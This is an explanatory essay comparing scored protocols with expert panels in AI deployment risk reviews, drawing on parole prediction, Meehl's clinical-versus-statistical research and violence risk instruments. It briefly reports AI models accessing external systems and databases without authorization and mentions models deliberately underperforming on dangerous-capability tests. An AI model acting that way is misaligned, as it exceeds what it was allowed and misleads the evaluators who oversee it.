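# Scored Checklists and Expert Panels in AI Deployment Risk Reviews

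## What a deployment review decides, and the ways to run one

An AI deployment review is an assessment of an AI system's risks before or during its release. It ends in a decision to release, restrict or withhold the system. Developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, run a review for each major release and usually publish a long account of it, called a system card.

Whoever runs a review has to decide how much to leave to judgment. Reviewers can follow a fixed protocol, asking the same questions about every system and using a set rule to turn the answers into a verdict. They can also show all the evidence to a panel of experts and ask what they think. Most real reviews fall somewhere in between. Parole boards, psychiatrists, army recruiters and grant agencies faced this choice long before AI companies did, and most measurements of how well each method works come from those fields.

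### Who reviews, and on what evidence

In late 2026, developers still do most of the reviewing themselves. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, company leaders approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The group uses one report on what the model can do and another on how well the safeguards work. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group then assesses the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, and advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

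Policies like this one set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company must add stronger safeguards or carry out a fuller risk analysis. Anthropic's policy, for example, includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Laws now support these policies. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and twelve co-authors (2026), explains that under California's SB 53, companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies get the power to check the claims. New York and Illinois have similar frameworks, and in May OpenAI (2026) published a document matching its practices to the California law and the European Union's Code of Practice.

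Outside evaluators also test some models. One is METR, an independent organization whose findings Anthropic cites in its own reviews. Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding this work, but *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports many open questions about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

The US government's role is newer and less public. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a classified benchmark of cyber ability and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Access is voluntary, and the order rules out using the arrangement to create a licensing requirement. The White House finalized the testing framework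 in August but had not released it by September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the result a "de facto" licensing system. The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes that overlap because no outsider can catch a mistake.

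The evidence in a review is a mixture of test results and opinion. Before releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic ran internal safety evaluations and had both staff and outsiders attack the model to find weaknesses (red-teaming), according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The released version sends certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and copying the model to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This hinders some legitimate scientific work, which Anthropic accepted in order to launch cautiously. The test results did not settle whether the underlying model met Anthropic's threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic judged that it fell short, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

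OpenAI's review of its Astra model took a similar course. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that new test results and expert assessments had led the company to conclude that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber ability, the top level in its framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* then laid out a partial release, with the most advanced cyber functions open at first only to a group of testers. When Astra launched in September, its system card (OpenAI, 2026) described it as the company's first model to reach the Critical level. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began work on another version of the framework, after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal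 testing.

### Four steps, and a choice at each

In any review, somebody has to gather evidence, rate it, combine the ratings into an overall view, and decide. These four steps come, with some adaptation, from research on violent offenders. Skeem and Monahan (2011), in *Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment*, argued that the usual contrast between clinical judgment and statistical formulas was too crude because many instruments fit neither category. They asked which parts of an assessment had rules: identifying the risk factors, measuring them, combining the measurements, and producing the final estimate of risk. A clinician working from experience alone has rules for none of these, and one with a standard list of risk factors has a rule only for the first. Users of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide follow rules for all four and may not adjust the final estimate.

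A deployment review has to go past an estimate to a decision, but the same questions apply:

- **Gathering.** Reviewers can run the same tests on every model, or they can follow whatever looks worrying in this one. A fixed list protects against forgetting. It also misses any danger that nobody thought to put on it.
- **Rating.** A rater can choose from answers with written definitions, or just say how bad the evidence looks.
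- **Combining.** Mechanical combination means using an explicit rule, so that the same inputs always give the same result. Holistic judgment means weighing the evidence in one's head, without a stated rule. (This is the step that researchers have studied most, and since the 1950s they have usually found the rule at least as accurate as the expert.)
- **Deciding.** A company can commit in advance to withhold any model above a certain score, or its leaders can treat the score as advice. A decision that departs from the score's recommendation is an override.

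The common methods differ in how far the rules extend.

| Method | Gathering | Rating | Combining | Deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic panel | open | open | open | open |
| Checklist | fixed | done or not done | open | usually open |
| Structured professional judgment | fixed | fixed | open | open |
| Scored protocol with overrides | fixed | fixed | fixed | open |
| Scored protocol without overrides | fixed | fixed | fixed | fixed |

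A checklist is a list of things that someone must do or confirm, and it produces no predictive score. Ticking "outside testers had access for two weeks" records the access but not what the testers found. A scored protocol has fixed items, fixed answer options and a fixed rule that turns the answers into a score or level. Structured professional judgment is a middle option in which assessors rate every item on a fixed list and then reach the verdict by judgment, without adding up the ratings. With the HCR-20, a well-known instrument of this kind for assessing violence risk, they mark each factor as absent, possibly present or definitely present, and may call someone high-risk based on a single factor.

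A review can have rules for its later steps without having any for its earlier ones, though the table may suggest otherwise. Ten experts could each read whatever they liked, rate the model from 1 to 10 on instinct, and agree beforehand to block the release if the average passed 7. The gathering and rating would be unstructured, but everything afterwards would follow fixed rules. Something like this unstructured rating is common in industry. *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) found that organizations rely heavily on subjective scores for how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Multiplying the two scores does not make the result more reliable than the scores themselves.

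OpenAI's August conclusion about Astra used a different mixture of methods. The company had written down the threshold beforehand, but it used judgment to combine the test results with expert assessments. Anthropic often states its verdicts in words. In the system card for the later Fable 5.1, it changed its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low", explaining that it had become more uncertain after recent incidents. A checklist would probably not have captured that reason.

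*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype for a far more structured review. An outside reviewer interviews people in set roles, from the organization's leaders to the communities the system affects, and collects data, code and documentation. The reviewer then grades each part of the system's life on a four-level scale (lagging, basic, intermediate, industry-leading), once for the process and once for the outcome, and applies written rules to reach one of four overall grades, one of which means that the reviewer did not get enough access to judge. The team tried the procedure on a document-tagging tool that a large firm had already retired and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and also interviewed six experts. They call the results exploratory, but by their account about two-thirds of existing tools for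 responsible AI come with no evidence that they are usable or effective.

Their scale also leaves a lot to reviewers' judgment, even though its ratings are fixed. On one item, a system is "basic" if it fits some existing best practices and "intermediate" if it fits most of them. Two careful reviewers could easily disagree about which rating applies.

### Whether raters agree, and whether they are right

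Inter-rater reliability is how consistently different raters rate the same case. Predictive validity is how well a rating predicts what later happens. Reliability is easier to measure because it requires only a second rater, not data on later outcomes.

The share of cases on which two raters agree can be badly misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two reviewers look at the same 100 AI systems, and each calls 10 of them high-risk. They agree on 86 systems, but 83 of those are systems that both called low-risk. They agree on only 3 high-risk systems, and each flagged 7 that the other passed.

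Now suppose the reviewers had handed out their 10 high-risk labels at random. Both would say "high" in 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of cases and both would say "low" in 0.90 × 0.90 = 81%, so they would agree 82% of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for this problem, is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.86 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = \frac{0.04}{0.18} \approx 0.22$$

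A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, which researchers still quote, values from 0.21 to 0.40 count as "fair" and values above 0.60 as "substantial", so these reviewers barely reach "fair". A system flagged by one reviewer has only a 30% chance of being flagged by the other, so a company's result depends heavily on which reviewer it gets.

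Kappa in this form suits two raters and simple categories. Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement that raters show with the disagreement that chance would produce, and it copes with any number of raters, with gaps in the data and with ordered or numerical scales. For the two reviewers above it comes to about 0.23. Krippendorff's own advice was to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions down to 0.667. (Cronbach's alpha, despite the name, measures something else, namely how well the items on one instrument go together.)

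The usual statistic for numerical scores is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is roughly the share of variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the cases, rather than from differences between raters or from noise. An ICC can describe one rater's score or the average of several raters' scores, and the second is much higher. If a single rater's ICC is 0.40, the average of five independent raters has an ICC of about 0.77. Readers need to know which kind of ICC a paper reports to interpret the figure.

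The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Why Inter-Rater Reliability Matters for Recidivism Risk Assessment* reports that an ICC below 0.40 is usually considered inadequate, 0.40 to 0.59 adequate, 0.60 to 0.74 good, and 0.75 or more excellent. The researchers Duwe and Rocque consider these labels too generous. They would call anything below 0.75 poor and reserve "excellent" for 0.95 and up.

Their reason comes from Minnesota, where prison staff scored a reoffending instrument by hand. The staff agreed well, with intraclass correlations (ICCs) from 0.81 to 0.94, but an automated version predicted reoffending better, and the gap widened as agreement fell. Where the ICC was only "good" by the usual bands, the hand-scored version's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.05 lower. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender scored higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, so 0.5 is no better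 than guessing. Duwe and Rocque estimated that, with about 8,000 people leaving the state's prisons each year, this loss would mean more than 1,000 extra misclassifications annually.

Disagreement among raters reduces accuracy, but agreement does not ensure it, because raters can share a mistake. For example, a test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer shows whether they have crossed a threshold. Twenty reviewers who read the same top score and apply the same rule will give the same rating. Their kappa, alpha and ICC could all be close to perfect across a set of models, even though the ratings would not show which of the strongest models is dangerous. An expert panel can also share a mistake if its members all trained in the same place, read the same summary, or follow whoever speaks first.

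### The missing outcomes

Duwe and Rocque could count errors because Minnesota eventually finds out who reoffends. The state knows the base rate, meaning the share of the whole group for whom the outcome occurs, and can check scores against thousands of new cases every year. If the instrument is wrong, someone can see that in the records and change the weights.

Reviewers of frontier AI have no comparable way to check their judgments about catastrophe, the outcome that matters most. If each release of a frontier model carried a 1% risk of catastrophe, which most people would find intolerable, the chance of getting through 100 releases without one would still be about 37% (0.99^100). A clean record of that length would not be enough to tell a careful review process from a reckless one, and the early releases in it would be of much weaker models than the one now under review. Restrictions make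 the record even harder to interpret. If a company limits a model's hacking abilities and no disaster follows, the restriction may have prevented one, or there may have been nothing to prevent.

Smaller failures now happen. Ziosi and the other Carnegie authors point to models that have exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to external databases, and they expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious. They say policymakers must choose between acting early on thin evidence and waiting while the danger grows, and they see SB 53 partly as a way to produce the missing evidence. Reviewers could eventually use incident reports to check whether the models they rated riskier cause more trouble. A record of small failures may or may not be good evidence about the chance of a catastrophic one, and no number of small failures can settle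 that directly.

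## Parole boards and the formula: the studies that followed Meehl

The Illinois parole board of the 1920s had the outcome data that AI reviewers lack. It had to decide on each prisoner without knowing how he would behave, but within a few years its records showed whether he had violated parole. Ernest Burgess, a sociologist who worked with the board, used those records to compare a scored protocol with the judgment of psychiatrists, and published the results in 1928. Later reviewers of this research know of no earlier comparison.

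### Burgess's 21 points

Burgess took the records of 3,000 parolees, 1,000 from each of three Illinois prisons. Schuessler (1955) describes the scoring in *Parole Prediction*. For each of 21 facts, such as type of offense, nationality and number of associates, Burgess worked out how often the men in each category had violated parole. A man got one point for every fact that put him in a category with a below-average violation rate, so scores could run from 0 to 21.

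Only one of the 68 men with 16 or more points violated parole, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

Two prison psychiatrists had also classed men as likely to violate, unlikely to violate, or doubtful. Published accounts disagree about how well Burgess's scores did against their judgments, because turning scores into predictions requires choosing a cutoff. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, predicts success for men with at least ten points. The psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book made such comparisons famous, gave figures that match a cutoff of seven, according to the extracts in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Both sets of figures follow from the results table that Schuessler reprinted.

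| Method | Of those predicted to succeed, share who did | Of those predicted to fail, share who did |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrist A | 85% | 30% |
| Psychiatrist B | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess, cutoff of 10 | 86% | 51% |
| Burgess, cutoff of 7 | 76% | 69% |

With a cutoff of ten, the score equals or beats both psychiatrists at picking both successes and failures. With a cutoff of seven, it is somewhat worse than they are at picking successes and much better at picking failures. The psychiatrists had an advantage at both cutoffs, because they could set doubtful cases aside and Burgess had to classify everybody. His report does not show how many men they skipped.

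The score was still a weak predictor. About 28.5% of the men in the table violated parole, so a board that predicted success for everyone would have been right 71.5% of the time. Burgess's score was right for 72.2% of the men with a cutoff of ten and 75.7% with a cutoff of seven. Schuessler reports that Ohlin and Duncan ran the same check on 22 published parole tables in 1949 and found that using a table cut errors by an average of only 16% compared with guessing from the base rate.

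Burgess also tested his points on the same men whose records he had used to derive them, which makes any formula look more accurate than it is. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, consider the effect negligible because the sample was large and Burgess neither dropped factors nor tuned their weights. They write that expert opinion determined which factors were favorable, but in Schuessler's account violation rates determined this, which leaves a little more room for inflated accuracy. Grove and Meehl also correct Meehl's earlier sample size of 1,000 men, which was too low. However, the groups in the reprinted table add up to 1,000, so the hit rates may cover only a third of the parolees.

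Parole tables became less accurate over time. Illinois researchers scored 9,000 cases and produced a new table in 1938, and Hakeem then checked it against 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940. The men violated consistently less often than the table predicted, by about 13% on average. Ohlin found the same problem among 8,013 later parolees and found a way to correct it. Violations in the first year of parole had a constant relation to the total over five years, so he could use each year's early violations to update the whole table.

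Knowing the men better did not help much. In 1934 Laune asked several prisoners for their hunches about how 150 fellow inmates would do on parole. By 1950 Ohlin and Lawrence could check the outcomes for 110 of those inmates, and the hunches had done slightly worse than Burgess's method. Neither predicted much better than the base rate.

### Meehl's question

Psychoanalysis drew Meehl to psychology as a teenager, and strict behaviorists at the University of Minnesota later trained him. He knew both sides of the quarrel between people who saw every patient as unique and people who wanted to count cases. His book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, addressed the fairly narrow question of whether a statistical rule or a clinician's judgment predicts more accurately when a decision has few possible outcomes and the data are fixed.

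Recht describes the limits in that question. The outcomes have to come from a short list, usually yes or no, such as whether a man will reoffend or a student will pass. Meehl thought clinicians indispensable for open-ended questions. The clinician and the formula must use the same data, which can be of any kind. Meehl separated the kind of data from the method of combining it, so a psychiatrist's impression can go into a formula, and a clinician can weigh test scores in his head. Accuracy means average accuracy over many cases. A clinician may notice something that no table includes, such as the broken leg that will keep a regular moviegoer at home, but Meehl would credit such insights only if they raised the clinician's hit rate.

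Meehl found 16 to 20 studies comparing statistical predictions with clinicians' predictions, depending on how strictly he applied his standards. In all but one, the statistical predictions were about as good as the clinicians' or better.

Sarbin's 1943 study of 162 Minnesota freshmen is typical. A clerk predicted first-term grades by putting each student's high school rank and aptitude test score into an equation from an earlier class. Five counselors, four of whom had doctorates, used the same two numbers plus interest and personality tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. The counselors' predictions correlated 0.35 with the men's grades and 0.69 with the women's, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The clerk's correlations were 0.45 and 0.70.

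The gap was wider in Wittman's 1941 study. She built a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Some items were very interpretive psychiatric ratings, and she set the weights by judgment, drawing on earlier research. Based on the figures that Grove and Meehl reproduce, her scale put about 81% of 343 patients in the correct one of five outcome groups, compared with about 45% for the psychiatric staff.

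In another study in Meehl's book, three skilled judges read clients' initial interviews, rated fairly specific features of each case, and predicted whether the client would make progress. Their overall predictions were worthless, and the judges contradicted each other. A crude formula that combined their specific ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with later progress in the cases used to derive it, and 0.52 in 47 new ones. The judges had noticed useful things but failed to combine them. This is a reason for deployment reviews to ask experts to rate specific points and to use a rule to combine the ratings.

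Meehl was more careful about this evidence than his reputation suggests. Almost all the studies tested predictions of success in school or training, reoffending, or recovery from a major psychosis. He noted that little was known about how skilled the clinicians were, and he did not yet accept Sarbin's sweeping conclusion. He also wanted further research on where each method does better.

### Three meta-analyses

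In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) searched for every English-language study since the 1920s that had used both human judgment and a mechanical method to predict human behavior or health. They found 136 studies, with 617 comparisons. They left out studies in which the two methods made predictions about different people, and those in which clinicians could skip hard cases that the formula had to classify. The clinicians had more information than the formula in most of the studies and never had less.

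Each study counted for one side only if the gap was big enough to matter in practice, roughly a 60% hit rate against 50%. (Recht gives the margin as five points, but Grove and Meehl's own example is ten.) By this standard, 64 studies favored the formula, 64 were about even and 8 favored the clinician. Other ways of analyzing the studies put the clinicians' share of wins as high as 16%. On average, mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate. The eight exceptions were not concentrated in any field or profession, and clinicians' training and experience made little difference. Clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview.

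The formula and expert judgment tied in almost half of the studies, and Grove and Meehl would count a tie in the formula's favor because a formula usually costs less. That makes sense for a hospital with thousands of patients. A company that reviews a few frontier models a year would save much less, so for that company a tie means either method would do.

Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) looked at 56 years of research on mental health practitioners. In the 48 comparisons that met their strictest standards, statistical methods were 13% more accurate. Recht reports that 52% of these comparisons favored the statistical method, 38% were about even and 10% favored the clinician. The size of the gap depended on the type of prediction, the setting, the formula, and how much information each side had.

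For hiring and university admissions the main source is Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*. They found 17 studies with 25 samples of people. Each study had combined applicants' test scores, interviews and other records both by rule and by judgment, and the judges always had at least as much information as the rule. These are the average correlations with later results:

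| Outcome | Formula | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Results in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade point average | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The formula's correlations are estimates of what it could reach with plenty of data. Many of the formulas had weights fitted to a few dozen people, and such weights do worse on new applicants. After the strictest correction for this, the formula no longer had a lead on two of the five outcomes, though judgment was not ahead on any. By the raw correlations, judgment beat the formula in one of the 25 samples, a group of 38 students.

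Kuncel and colleagues estimate that a firm that hires three applicants in ten loses about a quarter of the additional good hires its selection system could provide if it combines the evidence holistically rather than by formula. The judges in these studies knew the jobs and the organizations.

### Consistency and weights

People are inconsistent. A judge who usually cares most about past achievement will give it less weight for one candidate and more for the next, often without a good reason. A formula gives the same answer to the same inputs every time, and it doesn't get tired or forget. Mata (2026), in the university lecture *Evidence-based decision making*, lists fatigue, forgetfulness and the lack of prompt feedback on mistakes among the handicaps of human judges.

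Mata cites a 2015 meta-analysis in which clinicians' confidence had a correlation of only about 0.15 with their accuracy, so confidence accounts for about 2% of the differences in accuracy. This suggests that experts can't make up for their inconsistency by judging when to trust themselves, which is a problem for any review panel that defers to its most confident member.

The weights in a formula matter less than one might expect. In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes compared human predictions with what he called improper linear models, which are weighted sums whose weights nobody had optimized. Some weighted every factor equally, some used random weights that counted each factor in the right direction, and some copied the weights a human judge seemed to use. All of them did better than clinical intuition.

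A small calculation shows why. Suppose two factors have a correlation of 0.3 with each other, and the best formula counts one of them twice as heavily as the other. A sum that counts them equally still has a correlation of 0.97 with the best formula:

$$\frac{3(1+0.3)}{\sqrt{(5+4\times0.3)(2+2\times0.3)}} \approx 0.97$$

If the best formula predicts the outcome at 0.70, the equal-weight version predicts it at 0.68. Subtracting a factor that should be added reduces accuracy by much more than that.

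The parole researchers had found the same thing. Vold found in 1931 that weighted and unweighted scores put his Minnesota parolees in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.92, and Ohlin later predicted outcomes as well with 12 of Burgess's items as with all 21. Dawes argued that even a simple sum outperforms the expert, though Grove and Meehl point out that formulas with fitted weights did better than simple sums in the 136 studies.

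### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik pictured a judge as someone looking at an outcome through a lens made of cues, such as test scores or facts in a file. His followers turned the picture into an equation that splits a judge's accuracy into parts. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, give it in this form:

$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

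- $r_a$ is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the judge's predictions and what happened.
- $R_e$ is how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcome. It is a ceiling for weighted sums and has nothing to do with the judge.
- $R_s$ is the judge's consistency, or how well some weighted sum of the cues reproduces the judge's own predictions.
- $G$ is how closely the judge's usual weights match the best ones. It is the correlation between the predictions of those two weighted sums.
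- $C$ is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge tends to depart from the usual weighting in the cases where the outcome also departs from the best formula, so it measures knowledge that the formula lacks.

For a good judge with $G = 0.95$, $R_e = 0.70$, $R_s = 0.75$ and $C = 0.10$, the first part of the equation is 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.75 ≈ 0.50. The second is 0.10 × 0.714 × 0.661 ≈ 0.05, so the judge's accuracy is about 0.55.

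A formula that copies the judge's own usual weights applies them the same way every time, so $R_s$ becomes 1 and the second part drops out, leaving $G R_e$ = 0.95 × 0.70, or about 0.67. The formula is more accurate than the judge, even though it leaves out everything the judge knew beyond the cues. To be more accurate than this formula, the judge would need a $C$ above about 0.35, since (0.665 − 0.499) / 0.472 ≈ 0.35, and beating the best formula, at 0.70, would take a $C$ of about 0.43. In the research that Kuncel and colleagues review, $C$ is usually zero or very small.

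Real gains from copying a judge are usually smaller than the 0.12 in this example. Kaufmann and Wittmann list 39 results from medicine, business, education and psychology, and the median gain in their figures is about 0.04, though some gains were large. The judge did better than the copy in 10 of the 39. Three of those 10 come from one study in which clinicians and students estimated IQ from inkblot tests and beat their copies by 0.14 to 0.19. Kaufmann and Wittmann found larger gains for outcomes that could be measured objectively, and no clear difference between experts and novices.

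A judge who is less accurate than the formula may still be worth consulting. If $C$ is raised to 0.30 in the example, the judge alone scores 0.64, still lower than the copy. But adding the judge's opinion to the formula, with the right weight, would raise the formula's accuracy from 0.70 to about 0.73.

### Recht's objection

Recht, who accepts the findings, thinks that Meehl settled the contest when he chose how to score it. The proof takes a few lines. Put everyone with the same data $x$ in one group. Let $w_x$ be the group's share of all the people, $q_x$ the share of the group for whom the outcome occurred, $p_x$ the prediction for the group, and $S(p, y)$ the score for predicting $p$ when the outcome was $y$. Anyone who predicts from $x$ alone has to treat the whole group alike, so the average score is

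$$S_{\text{avg}} = \sum_x w_x\Big((1-q_x)\,S(p_x,0) + q_x\,S(p_x,1)\Big)$$

Each group has its own term, and the best prediction for a group depends only on its rate $q_x$ and the scoring rule. If the score is the squared error, the best prediction is $q_x$. Choosing the metric therefore also determines the best procedure, which is statistical. Recht calls this metrical determinism.

The best cutoff in Burgess's table depends on how errors are weighted. If all errors count the same, the best rule predicts failure for any group in which more than half the men violated, which gives a cutoff of seven. If a missed violation counts one and a half times as much as a false alarm, the dividing line drops from 50% to 40%. The cutoff then moves to ten, because 43.9% of the men with seven to nine points violated. Meehl's figures and Recht's both describe the best use of the same scores, but with different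 weights on the errors. According to *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015), differences between such rules and doctors' judgment probably come from different thresholds for calling a test positive. Which is preferable then depends on the harm that each kind of error does.

Recht goes too far in saying that statistical rules win "almost by definition". The proof limits how accurate any prediction from the same data can be, and a perfectly consistent clinician with the right weights would reach that limit. The evidence that clinicians fall short comes from studies, not from the proof, and the low values of $R_s$ are much of the reason they do. The proof also does not guarantee that a given formula gets near the limit, as the Illinois tables showed when violation rates fell. Recht warns that prediction rules go stale and need constant upkeep.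 In most of the 136 studies, the clinicians had extra information, so the limit did not apply to them, but they still rarely did better than the formulas.

His argument is stronger on what the score leaves out. Doctors and judges often weigh benefits that no actuarial evaluation records, and people affected by a decision care more about their own case than about the average. He also worries that people who spend their days following rules lose their expertise. Grove and Meehl answer the point about individuals with a game of Russian roulette. If a dictator made you play once and let you choose between a revolver with one bullet and a revolver with five, the odds would matter even though there would never be a second round. The example works because everyone knows how many bullets each revolver holds.

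### Meehl's conditions in an AI deployment review

The decision to release, restrict or withhold a model usually has a short list of possible outcomes, as do narrow questions such as whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. But nobody has a complete list of the ways a new model might cause harm, and Meehl would have left the question of what could go wrong to experts.

The formula and the experts can work from the same recorded data when the evidence is test scores, and increasingly when it is anything else. In 1954 someone had to turn an interview into numbers by hand, but language models can now process transcripts and written reports. Where only a person can judge the evidence, that person's rating can become an input to the formula, as it did on Wittman's scale.

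A parole board can judge a method by its average results because it sees thousands of prisoners, and one bad release has little effect on the total. A frontier developer reviews a handful of models a year, and a single mistake could outweigh all its other decisions together. In principle the scoring rule can handle this by counting a missed catastrophe as thousands of times worse than a needless delay. The best decision then depends on whether the chance of catastrophe is, say, 1 in 500 or 1 in 50,000, and reviewers have no good way to tell which.

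A formula built on past cases assumes that future cases will resemble them. This assumption fails more badly for frontier models than it did in Illinois, where tables went out of date within a few years because parolees' behavior changed. Frontier models change in months, and each new one can do things that no earlier model in the record could. Experts have the same problem, because, as Grove and Meehl point out, the "subjective equation" in a clinician's head also comes from past cases. A reviewer whose sense of danger comes from the models of 2024 is also relying on outdated cases.

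Reviewers can count small AI incidents but not catastrophes, so nobody can fit weights to the outcome that matters most, or compare the hit rates of a panel and a protocol on it. Ohlin could update his parole tables from early failures because he knew how they related to the final total of failures. No one has established such a relation between small AI incidents and large ones.

Without outcome data, reviewers can't fit a formula to outcomes, which is the best kind, but they can still use cruder ones. To weight items equally, they need to know only whether a high score on each item means more risk or less. That is easy for most items and harder for a few. For example, a low score on a dangerous-capability test is reassuring unless the model underperformed on purpose. To copy a judge's weights, they need only a set of the judge's past ratings. For small samples, Kuncel and colleagues suggest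 taking weights from a group of experts. Grove and Meehl go further, arguing that a formula built from clinicians' pooled opinions would almost certainly do as well as the clinicians and probably somewhat better.

That forecast comes from fields where someone could eventually check it. In an AI review, reviewers can measure only one term of the lens equation today, $R_s$, for example by having the same experts rate a set of past and invented cases and seeing how well a fixed set of weights reproduces their verdicts. Measuring $G$, $R_e$ and $C$ requires outcomes. A panel that overrides a score because its members see something the tests missed is relying on a high $C$, and $C$ was usually close to zero in the fields where researchers could measure it.

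## Violence risk instruments: scores, guided judgment and unaided opinion

Discharge decisions in secure psychiatric hospitals resemble AI release decisions more closely than parole decisions do. Psychiatrists have to judge whether a patient who has seriously hurt someone will do it again, and repeat violence is uncommon. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) cites a violent reoffending rate of about 4% a year after discharge. Hospitals have used unaided opinion, scores and structured professional judgment to judge this risk, and researchers have tested all three.

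### One patient, three methods

Tom, an invented patient, is 31 and has schizophrenia. Two years ago he stopped taking his tablets, came to believe that his neighbor was poisoning his water, and broke the man's jaw. He has been well on the ward for a year and wants to go home to the same building.

A psychiatrist who gives an unaided opinion reads Tom's file, talks to him and decides for herself what matters. She may write "low risk" if his remorse and his quiet year impress her, while a colleague who dwells on the poisoning delusion may write "high risk". They have no written rule for checking which of them weighed the facts badly.

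The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) instead adds up points. Its developers followed several hundred men from a maximum-security psychiatric hospital in Ontario, chose 12 facts that predicted new violence, and assigned points to each. Tom gets 3 points because he did not live with both parents until he was 16, 2 for minor trouble at elementary school, 1 because he has never married, and 1 because his victim was a man. He loses 3 for schizophrenia, 3 for a low score on a psychopathy checklist, 2 for having no personality disorder, and 1 for his age at the time of the attack. The other four items (drinking, nonviolent crimes, earlier failures on release and the victim's injury) come to zero for him. His total is −2 on a scale from −26 to +38, which puts him in the fourth of nine bands. In the Ontario group, 17% of the men in that band committed another violent offense within seven years.

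Few clinicians would subtract points from a risk score for schizophrenia, but the developers did because the men with schizophrenia in their sample reoffended less often than the others.

The HCR-20 lists ten factors from the patient's history, five about his current state and five about the life he will return to. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment*, following the psychologist Stephen Hart and his colleagues, sets out what the assessor does after rating them. The assessor considers which factors matter in the case, writes an account of how they could lead to violence, plans how to manage the risk, and then gives a summary judgment.

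For Tom, she marks past violence, major mental illness and poor cooperation with treatment as definitely present. She writes that he is dangerous when he is off his medication and near somebody he suspects. She rates the risk as high if he goes back to the same building with a bottle of tablets, and moderate if he moves to supervised housing and accepts a monthly injection. His VRAG score is −2 either way, because the VRAG's items cover only his past and his diagnoses.

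An AI company could write something like the HCR-20 today, but it could not build a VRAG, because the VRAG's points come from outcomes. Psychologists and others already think guided judgment can be used for other problems. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations* proposes it for deciding whether defendants were responsible for their crimes, and *The Use of Structured Professional Judgement* (2026) applies it to the risk that a dog will bite. However, the HCR-20's factors come from research on who became violent, whereas a list for frontier models would rest mostly on its writers' opinions about what leads to catastrophe.

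### Whether instruments beat unaided opinion

For decades the case against unaided opinion seemed settled. In 1981 the psychologist John Monahan reviewed the five studies then available and estimated that clinicians who predicted violence were right at most a third of the time. Two years later, in *Barefoot v. Estelle*, the American Psychiatric Association asked the US Supreme Court to keep psychiatrists from testifying about long-term dangerousness. The Court compared the request to asking it to "disinvent the wheel" and refused.

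Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021), in *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*, checked how good the evidence for structured methods was and found nine earlier reviews. All six that drew a conclusion favored structured methods, but none of the nine had directly compared practical risk instruments with unaided judgment. The meta-analyses by Grove and Ægisdóttir, which hundreds of papers on violence risk cite as proof, each included ten or fewer studies of offending.

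The 46 underlying studies were of lower quality than the reviews, and Viljoen and her colleagues rated 41 of them as having a high risk of bias. Thirty dated from the 1980s or earlier. Only 15 used an assessor's explicit judgment of risk. Another 19 used a legal decision instead, which treated a recommendation to release someone as a forecast that he was safe, although judges also consider blame and the number of free beds.

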